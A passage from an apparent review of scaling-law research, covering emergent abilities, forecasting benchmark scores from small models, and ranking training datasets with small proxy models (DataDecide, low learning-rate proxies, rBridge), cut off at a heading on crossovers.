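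The direct formula also requires small models that have started to learn the task. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. They say extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies from test to test.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the series from 0.01% to 75%, the score follows one smooth formula, but anyone who tested only the first two models would probably have said they couldn't do the task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that one cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether large models gain abilities suddenly.

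"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collects dozens of examples of abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, while the 13-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did much better. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better, so a proxy with a thirtieth of the target's compute would have given no sign of the improvement.

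Flat scores could also mislead people about why a model was failing. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that this might be because it reads only from left to right. PaLM, a later Google model, also reads from left to right, but it was trained with about eight times as much compute and scored clearly above chance.

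Techniques could also be emergent. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only at about 10²³ operations and above. Training on written instructions worsened models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models with a different architecture. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed.

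Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 produces the whole answer with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. At 0.9 per token the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On a test of 200 such questions, the weaker model would usually score zero. Between the two models, the chance of getting a token right has not even doubled, but the score has gone from nothing to about a third. (The multiplication assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is a simplification.)

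When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models with measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps turned into gradual improvement. Quanta Magazine reported, for example, that larger models got progressively more digits right on addition problems.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They noted that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that the loss on the correct answer improved while the accuracy of small models stayed near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where the model does not have to get every part of a long answer right. They also could not tell from the smoother loss curve at what scale accuracy would start to rise.

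Later work supports both of these objections to some extent. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer). Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Du and colleagues therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. This definition would help forecasters, since loss is easier to predict than ability, but only if the threshold is already known from a model that has crossed it.

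Schaeffer and other colleagues examined a complication specific to multiple-choice accuracy in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). As Bhagia and colleagues summarise it, accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as to the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but picks the wrong one.

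Bhagia and colleagues tried to solve this with a loss that covers all the options. It tracked accuracy more closely on some tests, but it was harder to extrapolate, and the prediction error on MMLU for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. A measure closer to the target can therefore be a worse proxy if its value in large models is hard to predict from small ones.

So Schaeffer and colleagues' reply explains many of the sharpest curves and gives forecasters a practical way to see progress before accuracy moves. The jump in accuracy still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for one with most of the digits right. Forecasting the sum from the digits is possible in principle, but small errors compound with each token. If the true probability of getting each token right is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.87, the predicted score on a ten-token answer is 25%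 and the actual score is 35%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and colleagues also allowed that some real discontinuities could exist.

### How many tasks scale predictably

The examples in this dispute are hand-picked tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, instead took all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and counted how many improved predictably. They looked for a straight-line relationship between the task score and a simple transformation of the validation loss, which is the loss on text that the developer sets aside for measuring it.

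Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted this pattern. On the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, some rose and then fell, and some showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Others stayed flat and then climbed quickly. A curve with a bend might describe that last group, so the 39% applies only to one popular formula. But a developer whose small models are all on the flat part could not fit the bend.

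Lourie and colleagues also show that the choice of validation text can decide which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, by plotting scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, against loss. The RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but at a lower loss when the same models were measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages. A likely reason is that the RedPajama models predict code better, which lowers their loss on code without affecting how well they answer conversational questions.

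The same task can also scale smoothly in one experiment and irregularly in another, so at least some of the irregularity comes from the experiment rather than the task. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in *DataDecide*, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in *DataDecide*, apparently because the models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of losses.

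*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces an assumed formula with a small neural network that forecasts the rest of a training run from its beginning. The network's input is the sequence of test accuracies so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. Hu and colleagues trained the network on 144 *DataDecide* runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then gave it the first 20% of new runs, including models of up to 12 billion parameters and one with a partly different architecture.

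On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, even though the curves used the actual future loss and the network did not. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible model with past accuracies, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Adding only the average loss did not help. The network also gives a range for each forecast that is intended to contain the actual score 80% of the time, and it did so 77.6% of the time.

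These successes cover quite different distances:

| Study | Basis of the forecast | Target | Largest compute gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagia and colleagues | Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters | Models of 7 and 13 billion | About 200 | 4.0 points on 8 tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Larger runs, up to 17 billion parameters | 6.7 | 2.0 points on 12 tasks |
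| Hu and colleagues | The first 20% of a run | The rest of the same run | 5 | 2.0 points on 66 tasks |

Hu and colleagues' network can be used only after the developer has started the expensive run, so it could help them decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but not whether to begin one. Only the ladder models come close to the problem of forecasting a much larger model from small ones, and that study had the largest errors. None of the three studies contradicts Lourie and colleagues' count, because two concentrate on popular tests that small models can already do to some degree, and the third covers a short gap.

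### When equal loss means equal ability

All the two-step methods assume that models with the same loss have about the same ability. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the assumption by changing one part of the recipe at a time and checking whether the relationship moved. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, from their own models of about 420 million parameters and from public ones. For each recipe, they fitted

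L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where L_text is the loss on general text, L_test is the loss on the correct answers to test questions, the two E terms are the irreducible losses, and K and κ come from the fit.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a great deal, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokeniser or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, made little difference. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once and the optimiser settings had little or no effect. Two models trained on the same data to the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests, even if they differ in size or architecture.

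This supports comparing architectures by loss, as in the pre-norm and post-norm experiment. It also fits the C4 and RedPajama reversal, where the data differed. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measure ability by the loss on correct answers rather than by accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the curve fitted their Mamba models well even though none of them beat chance. So even when test loss matches closely, converting it to accuracy remains difficult.

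Training after pretraining can also break the correspondence between loss and what a model can do, as reinforcement learning did for o3. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler case of fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They then fine-tuned every variant on three groups of tasks and checked how often perplexity before fine-tuning correctly predicted which of two variants would perform better afterwards.

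Lower perplexity identified the better variant in only 33% to 38% of the 1,225 pairs, which is worse than chance. The different training objectives probably account for part of this. Some variants were trained to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it from left to right, and ordinary perplexity measures only left-to-right continuation. A perplexity based on filling gaps picked the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. The best single indicator for each group of tasks was right in 70% to 77%, and a classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on five indicators reached 73% to 75% on variants left out of its training.

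Across models of very different sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better results after fine-tuning, because scale improves both. When the models are all the same size, scale can't produce this correlation, and the remaining differences come from the choices the developer is trying to compare. Perplexity can therefore correlate strongly with fine-tuned results across a whole family of models, even if the correlation is useless or reversed among candidates of the same size.

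### Forecasts from public models

A forecaster who can't afford to train a series of small models can use models that others have published. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed "observational" scaling laws based on such models. They summarise a model's results on many tests with a few underlying factors, then relate those factors to compute and to scores on a particular test. This is difficult because public models differ in almost everything else as well as compute.

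Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. The models are tested after any further training by their developers. The estimates use about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the estimate is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

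To test whether such estimates last, Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, which still allows up to 4% of models to beat the curve instead of the intended 2%. The mathematics curve kept moving up. By the end of the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on the mathematics problems, up from about 3% at the start, but only 52% on a harder version of MMLU. Better training after pretraining apparently improved mathematics much more than knowledge, where larger models kept their advantage.

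These checks used only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. They show how long an estimate stays valid as methods improve, but they don't test a forecast for a model larger than any in the data. The curve also describes what the best teams have achieved with a given budget, so a developer with an ordinary recipe should expect results below it.

### Cheap stand-ins for agent tests

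Even when a model already exists, testing it can be expensive. Agent benchmarks give a model tools and a long task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug fixing, costs about $600. Most ordinary test questions cost about a cent each.

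PACE predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its results on ordinary questions. Song and colleagues used results from 14 models on four agent benchmarks and nearly 60,000 questions from 19 cheaper tests. For each agent benchmark, the method picks 100 questions, partly by how closely success on a question follows the models' ranking on that benchmark and partly by how much the question reveals about the overall pattern of scores. It then fits a weighted sum of the results to predict the agent score. With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by chance, so Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, repeated the selection and fit with the other 13, and forecast the missing model's score.

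The method had an average error of 3.8 points and ranked 84% of pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of the full evaluation. Here too, a small error did not guarantee a good ranking. SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error of the four benchmarks, 2.1 points, but the worst ranking, with 79% of pairs correct. On SWT-Bench, where a model writes tests that expose a bug, the error was larger, at 5.1 points, but the method ranked 90% of pairs correctly.

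The questions that PACE selects do not always resemble the target test. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict it came from tests with images. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models could already answer the ordinary coding questions, so those questions no longer separated the models, while the visual ones did. The prediction works as long as models that are good at visual puzzles also tend to be good at fixing bugs. A developer who improved only a model's vision would raise its predicted score without improving its coding. Song and colleagues warn that the error may also grow for models with a different architecture or training method. They recommend refreshing the set of reference models regularly, which means running full agent evaluations again.

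## Ranking options at small scale

A team can pick the best of several training datasets without forecasting the large model's score, as long as the datasets rank in the same order in the small model as in the large one.

This asks less of the small model than forecasting a level does. Suppose the small model's score with dataset i is

s_i = y_i + m + e_i

where y_i is the large model's score with the same dataset, m is an error that all the datasets share, and e_i is an error peculiar to dataset i. If small models score 30 points lower whatever they train on, m is −30 and s_i is useless as a forecast. But the difference between two datasets is

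s_i − s_j = (y_i − y_j) + (e_i − e_j)

and m has dropped out. The order comes out wrong only when the peculiar errors differ by more than the true scores do, in the opposite direction. Small models can also shrink every difference to a third of its eventual size without changing the order.

Researchers use several measures of how well two rankings agree. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, point out that one of them, Kendall's tau, is just decision accuracy on another scale (twice the decision accuracy, minus one). Spearman's rank correlation is

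ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's places in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 corresponds to about 80% of pairs in the right order, and 0.95 to about 90%.

### The DataDecide experiment

In earlier studies, researchers had usually trained one large model on the dataset they chose and found that it did well, so they couldn't tell whether another dataset would have done better. Magnusson and colleagues also trained large models on the rejected datasets, which took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

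Their 25 datasets include well-known collections of web text, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and many variants of them. Some variants leave out code or Reddit posts, some keep only the documents that a quality filter rates highest, and three mix two collections in different proportions. The team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset. It trained each combination of size and dataset with three random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, for a total of 1,050 models. The reference ranking is based on the billion-parameter models' accuracy, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and the three seeds.

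Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order, using about a fiftieth of the target's compute for each dataset. Decision accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Unfinished checkpoints ranked the datasets as well as finished models that had used the same amount of compute, so the learning-rate schedule, which complicates forecasts of loss, had little effect on the rankings. That makes sense if stopping early lowers all the datasets' scores by about the same amount.

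The average combines very different results from different tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target already ranked datasets well. HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, needed much more compute. Small models' rankings on it were almost useless below a certain amount of compute and improved steadily above it. On BoolQ, only unfinished checkpoints of the billion-parameter models themselves ranked datasets better than guessing.

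Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each dataset and choosing the dataset with the highest extrapolated score. None gave better decisions than ranking models of a single size with the same compute. Fitting a curve takes more compute because it needs at least three model sizes per dataset, and each curve has its own fitting error. In the notation above, extrapolation can remove most of m, which doesn't affect the ranking, but it adds to e_i, which does. Even when fitted to every smaller size, the most accurate of the eight methods missed the large models' scores by an average of 2.6 points.

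This doesn't rule out better scaling laws. One of the eight used Hoffmann's formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens, and it was off by 65 points on average. But all the models in the suite were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, a design that Kricheli and colleagues found makes that formula unstable. Fitting a curve is also the only one of these methods that could predict a crossover, where two datasets swap ranks as models grow.

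### What to measure on the small models

A small model's accuracy may be a poor guide even to a large model's accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues compared it with four continuous measures, all based on the probabilities the model gives the possible answers. Two of these worked at least as well as accuracy at most small sizes: the average probability of the correct answer, and the total probability of all the listed answers, right and wrong.

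It is odd that the total works, since it rises when a model assigns more probability to wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much text on the test's subject the model was trained on. A model trained on a lot of science text assigns more probability to all four answers to a science question than a model trained on none, and a larger model trained on the same text could learn to answer correctly.

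Taken on small models, these measures ranked over 80% of pairs correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, using 0.01% of the target's compute, about enough to train a model of 10 million parameters. The programming result is the most striking, because small models almost never write a working program and ranking by their accuracy did little better than chance. Over the last tenfold increase in compute before the target, accuracy tended to overtake the two probability measures, which sometimes got worse.

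The same change did not help on two mathematics tests, where decision accuracy stayed near chance. When Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the large models by the probability of the correct answer, the small models got more than 80% of pairs right, so they did contain information about mathematics. The billion-parameter models probably solved so few problems that their ranking by accuracy was mostly luck, which no proxy can predict.

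### Spread and noise

How reliable a ranking is depends on how far apart the options are (the spread) and on how much a score would change if the developer repeated the run (the noise). If both follow bell curves, and nothing else separates the small models' ranking from the true one, then

decision accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(spread / noise) / π

where spread is the standard deviation of the true scores across options and noise is the standard deviation across repeated runs of one option. When the two are equal, 75% of pairs come out right. A ratio of 1.4 gives 80% and a ratio of 3.1 gives 90%. Averaging repeated runs reduces noise by the square root of their number, so going from 80% to 90% would take about five runs of every option.

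This calculation is idealised, because some datasets suit small models better than large ones, and repeating the runs can't fix that. The target's score is also noisy. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most tests, the standard deviation in their billion-parameter models' accuracy between seeds could reach 2 points for some datasets. Averaging three seeds reduces that to about 1.2 points. Some of the 20% of pairs that the small models got wrong must therefore be near-ties, which the large models might order differently if retrained.

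A test can rank datasets reliably because its scores differ widely between datasets or because they vary little between seeds. In the 150-million-parameter models, ARC-Easy scores had a wide spread between datasets, while MMLU scores had a smaller spread but very little noise between seeds. Using the probability of the correct answer often helped because it increased the spread or reduced the noise.

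Heineman and colleagues turned this explanation into a measurement that takes little compute. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a test, divided by the average score. They define noise as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a single run, also divided by the average. To check whether one run is enough to estimate noise, they trained 20 models with one billion parameters each that differed only in starting parameters or data order. Across tests, the variation between checkpoints closely tracked the variation between separate runs, so developers can estimate noise from a single run.

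In the *DataDecide* models, the correlation between a test's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy was 0.79, so the ratio accounts for about 63% of the variance in decision accuracy between tests. Signal alone and noise alone were weakly related to decision accuracy.

They also replaced each test's usual score with bits per byte, the same length-adjusted loss on the correct answer that Bhagia and colleagues used. The ratios below come from billion-parameter models, and the decision accuracies come from using 150-million-parameter models to rank those larger models.

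| Test | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
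| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

The 90% on competition mathematics doesn't contradict the failure Magnusson and colleagues reported. In this experiment the small and large models always use the same score, so the 90% refers to predicting which large model has the lower loss on correct solutions. A developer would still need to check whether that model solves more problems. The ratios of 1.9 and 1.2 support the explanation that the large models' accuracy was the obstacle. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of 25 models was barely larger than one model's typical fluctuation between checkpoints.

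The table also shows that the ratio is an imperfect guide to decision accuracy, which rose by 21 points on HellaSwag, where the ratio hardly changed, and did not improve on PIQA, where the ratio doubled.

Two other changes need almost no extra computation. With proxies of 60 million parameters, averaging the scores of several late checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised decision accuracy on an average of 30 tests from 68.9% to 71.3%. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, though this discards most of the questions. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of badly made questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with many labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because about seven would be expected by chance.

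### When the learning rate decides the winner

*DataDecide* trained all models of a given size with the same hyperparameters, whatever the dataset, a practice that Wang and colleagues criticise. To show that it can produce the wrong ranking, they trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with stricter filtering of repetitive documents. The original dataset gave the better model at one ordinary learning rate, both in loss and on benchmarks, but the more strictly filtered version gave the better model at a slightly higher rate.

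Comparing options at a single learning rate can also misrank them in larger models. In a test of six mixtures of better and worse web text with a billion-parameter model, a 70:30 mixture looked best at a learning rate of 0.003. With the learning rate tuned for each mixture, a 50:50 mixture had the lowest loss, by more than 0.05.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. The step changes the loss on validation text by approximately

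−ηa + (η²/2)b

where η is the learning rate. The alignment, a, measures how far the adjustment that helps on the training data also helps on the validation text. The curvature, b, measures how quickly the benefit fades as the model moves further in that direction. The alignment term is first-order, meaning proportional to η, and the curvature term is second-order, meaning proportional to η². At a very low learning rate only alignment matters, but at a higher one curvature can outweigh it.

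Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 8, and dataset B has 0.8 and 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079, so A looks better. The ranking reverses at 0.1, where A lowers the loss by 0.06 and B by 0.07.

Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, and rank the datasets by the resulting loss. The single-step argument doesn't justify this by itself. In the example, the best rate for A is 0.125, which lowers the loss by 0.0625, and the best rate for B is 0.4, which lowers it by 0.16. B is therefore the better dataset after tuning, but A ranks first at a very low rate.

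Wang and colleagues support the remedy with a proof for random-feature models, simple networks where only the last layer learns. If the network is wide enough, the learning rate low enough and the training long enough, two datasets rank the same way as they would by the lowest loss each could give in an infinitely wide network. Real language models are far more complicated, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates are too slow for training a complete model. The evidence for using low rates on language models is therefore mainly experimental.

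In one study, researchers tested 23 datasets, including mixtures of sources, filtered web text and versions with different amounts of repetition. They tuned the large model's learning rate, batch size and weight decay for each dataset, and trained more than 20,000 models in total. When the small models used a standard learning rate, their ranking of the datasets had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from a tuned 774-million-parameter model. With learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation was above 0.92 for small models from three different families.

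The best-known result is a correlation above 0.95 between 125-million-parameter proxies and tuned billion-parameter targets, which use about 64 times as much compute. The paper's text gives the proxies' learning rate as 10⁻⁵, but the caption of the corresponding chart gives 10⁻⁶. Both values are within the recommended range.

A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to ranking about 78% of pairs correctly, close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, and 0.95 corresponds to about 90%. The comparison with *DataDecide* is loose because Wang and colleagues rank datasets by loss on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, while *DataDecide* ranks them by test accuracy. The difference between 78% and 90% could matter a great deal to a developer who keeps only a few top datasets. With a standard learning rate, the best of those few could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset available.

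Very low learning rates also make the rankings vary less between repeated runs and settle early. With a 70-million-parameter proxy, the correlation passed 0.95 after about 27% of training. Changing the batch size or weight decay made little difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation directly by summing the alignment over the first 2,000 training steps. At low learning rates, the small and large models ranked the datasets almost identically by this sum. The small model's sum correlated with the tuned large model's results at about 0.88, even at learning rates where the small model's loss correlated with them at below 0.4. So at ordinary learning rates, the small model's training still contains useful information that its final loss obscures.

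On this account, training at a very low learning rate mainly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text, which is a reason for caution. Ten of the 23 datasets consist of parts of the Pile, and the main validation text also comes from the Pile, which may make the ranking easier. The method also improved rankings on most of the individual Pile sources and on benchmarks, so this overlap is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a developer who validates on text unlike the tasks that matter would get a consistent ranking that doesn't show which datasets are best for those tasks.

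Lourie and colleagues recommended a different solution to badly chosen hyperparameters, a thorough search at small scale. Wang and colleagues think this takes too much compute when every dataset needs its own search, and they regard the low learning rate as a temporary fix until developers can choose data and hyperparameters together.

### Testing small models on expert reasoning

Even the probability of a correct answer is a poor measure of reasoning if the answer is a single number at the end of a long calculation. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces rBridge, a method that measures how well a small model predicts a frontier model's written reasoning. rBridge weights the small model's loss on each token by the frontier model's confidence in that token. This is meant to give steps in the argument more weight than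 line breaks and turns of phrase.

Using proxies with fewer than 100 million parameters, rBridge correctly ordered 80.8% of pairs of the 25 *DataDecide* datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter target. It matched the decision accuracy of five older measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. This test used only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because models of this size perform too erratically on harder reasoning tests.

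Koh and colleagues also used a model of 1 billion parameters to predict models of 13 billion and 32 billion on six benchmarks, including the same two. All the models trained on the same dataset, and the test compared points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. A curve relating the small model's rBridge score to the 13-billion-parameter model's benchmark score explained 87% of the variation on average, compared with 30% when using the small model's own benchmark score. For the 32-billion-parameter model, rBridge explained 83%. This could help a developer decide whether more training is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that rBridge can rank rival datasets at those sizes.

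Most of the improvement came from using the frontier model's reasoning. Removing the token weights lowered the figure for the 13-billion-parameter model only from 87.4% to 86.7%.

The study's largest comparison of rival datasets involved two datasets and 7-billion-parameter models. Koh and colleagues fitted a curve on one dataset, applied it to a billion-parameter model trained on the other, and predicted the correct winner on all five benchmarks. Four of the predicted scores were within 1.5 points of the actual ones, and the fifth was off by almost 10. The five correct predictions are much weaker evidence than they would be if they came from five separate pairs of datasets, because a dataset that is better overall tends to win on most benchmarks.

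Patel and colleagues extend the same idea. They calculate ten statistics from a model's predictions on expert solutions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely tokens. They average each statistic in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, which makes 80 metrics. Unlike rBridge, this method needs only the expert's text, not the expert's probabilities, so human solutions would also work.

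Patel and colleagues' most prominent result comes from a weighted combination of all 80 metrics, which they fitted on some benchmarks and tested on others. Its Spearman correlation with accuracy on six hard reasoning benchmarks was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric, chosen in the same way, 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text, and 0.33 for rBridge. A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to ranking roughly 81% of pairs of models correctly, and 0.36 to roughly 62%. This comparison covers the 18 finished models, so it shows that expert solutions help to rank existing models without running the benchmark, but it does not show whether they help to predict large models from small ones.

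Patel and colleagues returned to *DataDecide* to study small-to-large prediction. Their best metric ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly using models of 4 million parameters, which took roughly 100,000 times less compute than the target. Ranking pairs equally well by ordinary test accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute as those small models.

The figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Patel and colleagues chose the best of 80 metrics after seeing how all of them did on these datasets. That metric measured how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five, with more weight on common tokens. When they ranked finished models, the single metric they selected most often gave more weight to rare tokens. They say that no single metric was best everywhere, and a developer with new datasets would not know in advance which to use.

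### Whether data affect small and large models alike

All these methods depend on a change in training data having similar effects on small and large models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and four were selected automatically. The researchers compared the models' losses on six kinds of text.

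The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest models, generally tracked the largest models' losses closely from one dataset to the next. The losses of the smallest models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, tracked them about as closely on four of the six tests but less closely on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which ask for factual answers.

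The small models' accuracy was at or below chance on HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but the differences in their loss between datasets still matched those of the large models. This agrees with the programming results in *DataDecide*, where the probability of the correct answer gave a good ranking before the models could produce a correct answer.

The agreement was less uniform for individual questions. On HellaSwag, small and large models responded to changes of dataset in the same way on most questions, but on SQuAD the relationship was weaker for many questions. A test's average score can therefore transfer well even if many of its questions don't. The ten datasets were also very different, so a correlation across them is weak evidence of how well a small model can separate two similar datasets.

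### How far the evidence reaches

The target models in nearly all these ranking experiments have between 760 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and frontier models train with hundreds of thousands of times more compute. The exception is Koh and colleagues' comparison of two datasets at 7 billion parameters. All the small-to-large comparisons test choices of training data, so they give little evidence about architectures or optimisers.

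How well small models rank datasets also depends on which datasets are compared. The 25 in *DataDecide* are popular collections and variations on them. Experiments on small models had already guided the design of some, including DCLM, but Magnusson and colleagues did not search for datasets that would score highest on their own small models. They warn that their 25 may not represent future datasets. A set like theirs also contains many pairs that are easy to rank. A developer refining an already good dataset compares options that are much closer together, so the same amount of noise causes more mistakes. An 80% hit rate on pairs also doesn't measure how good the top-ranked dataset is, which matters to someone who keeps only the winner.

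One experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues comes closer to a search. They used small proxy models to estimate how much each training example would improve a 760-million-parameter model on SQuAD or LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, then trained the large model on the examples with the highest estimates. Selecting data this way worked much better than random selection with every proxy size they tried, down to 125 million parameters. But the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used only a quarter of the large model's compute, whereas the losses on ten ready-made datasets had stayed correlated across a 175-fold gap.

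## Rankings that reverse as models grow

Small models pick the wrong method if a crossover, a scale at which two methods change places, lies between them and the target.

Two other patterns can look like a crossover. Two nearly equal methods may change order only because of random variation between runs. In a real crossover, the difference between the methods is larger than that variation at both small and large scale, which is hard to establish when a developer can afford only one large run per method. A method's lead can also shrink as models grow without reversing. Small-scale results then rank the methods correctly but overstate how much the better one will help at large scale.

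Researchers often express one method's lead over another as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the first method cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the gain falls from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow, the lead is shrinking, and if it falls below 1, the ranking has reversed.

### Where two curves cross

Suppose methods A and B both follow the scaling law in compute from earlier, with the same irreducible loss E:

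L_A = E + K_A/C^(g_A) and L_B = E + K_B/C^(g_B)

They have equal loss where the removable parts are equal. Setting K_A/C^(g_A) equal to K_B/C^(g_B) and solving for C gives

C* = (K_B/K_A)^(1/(g_B − g_A))

Suppose B is 5% worse than A at the smallest run (K_B = 1.05, K_A = 1.00) but improves slightly faster as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.055 against 0.050. The curves then cross at 1.05^200, or about 17,000, times the compute of the smallest run.

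| Compute C | Removable loss, A | Removable loss, B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5.0% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 2.6% worse |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.3% worse |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.491 | 2.0% better |

A developer with runs at 1 and 100 units would see A win both times, though B's deficit would have almost halved. The shrinking deficit is a useful warning, but it isn't enough to locate the crossing, because the exponents differ by so little that small errors move it a long way. If B really starts 4% worse, the curves cross at about 2,600 units, and if it starts 6% worse, at about 115,000. If the two methods have different irreducible losses, the one with the lower value eventually wins whatever the exponents are.

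### Three reversals from Google DeepMind

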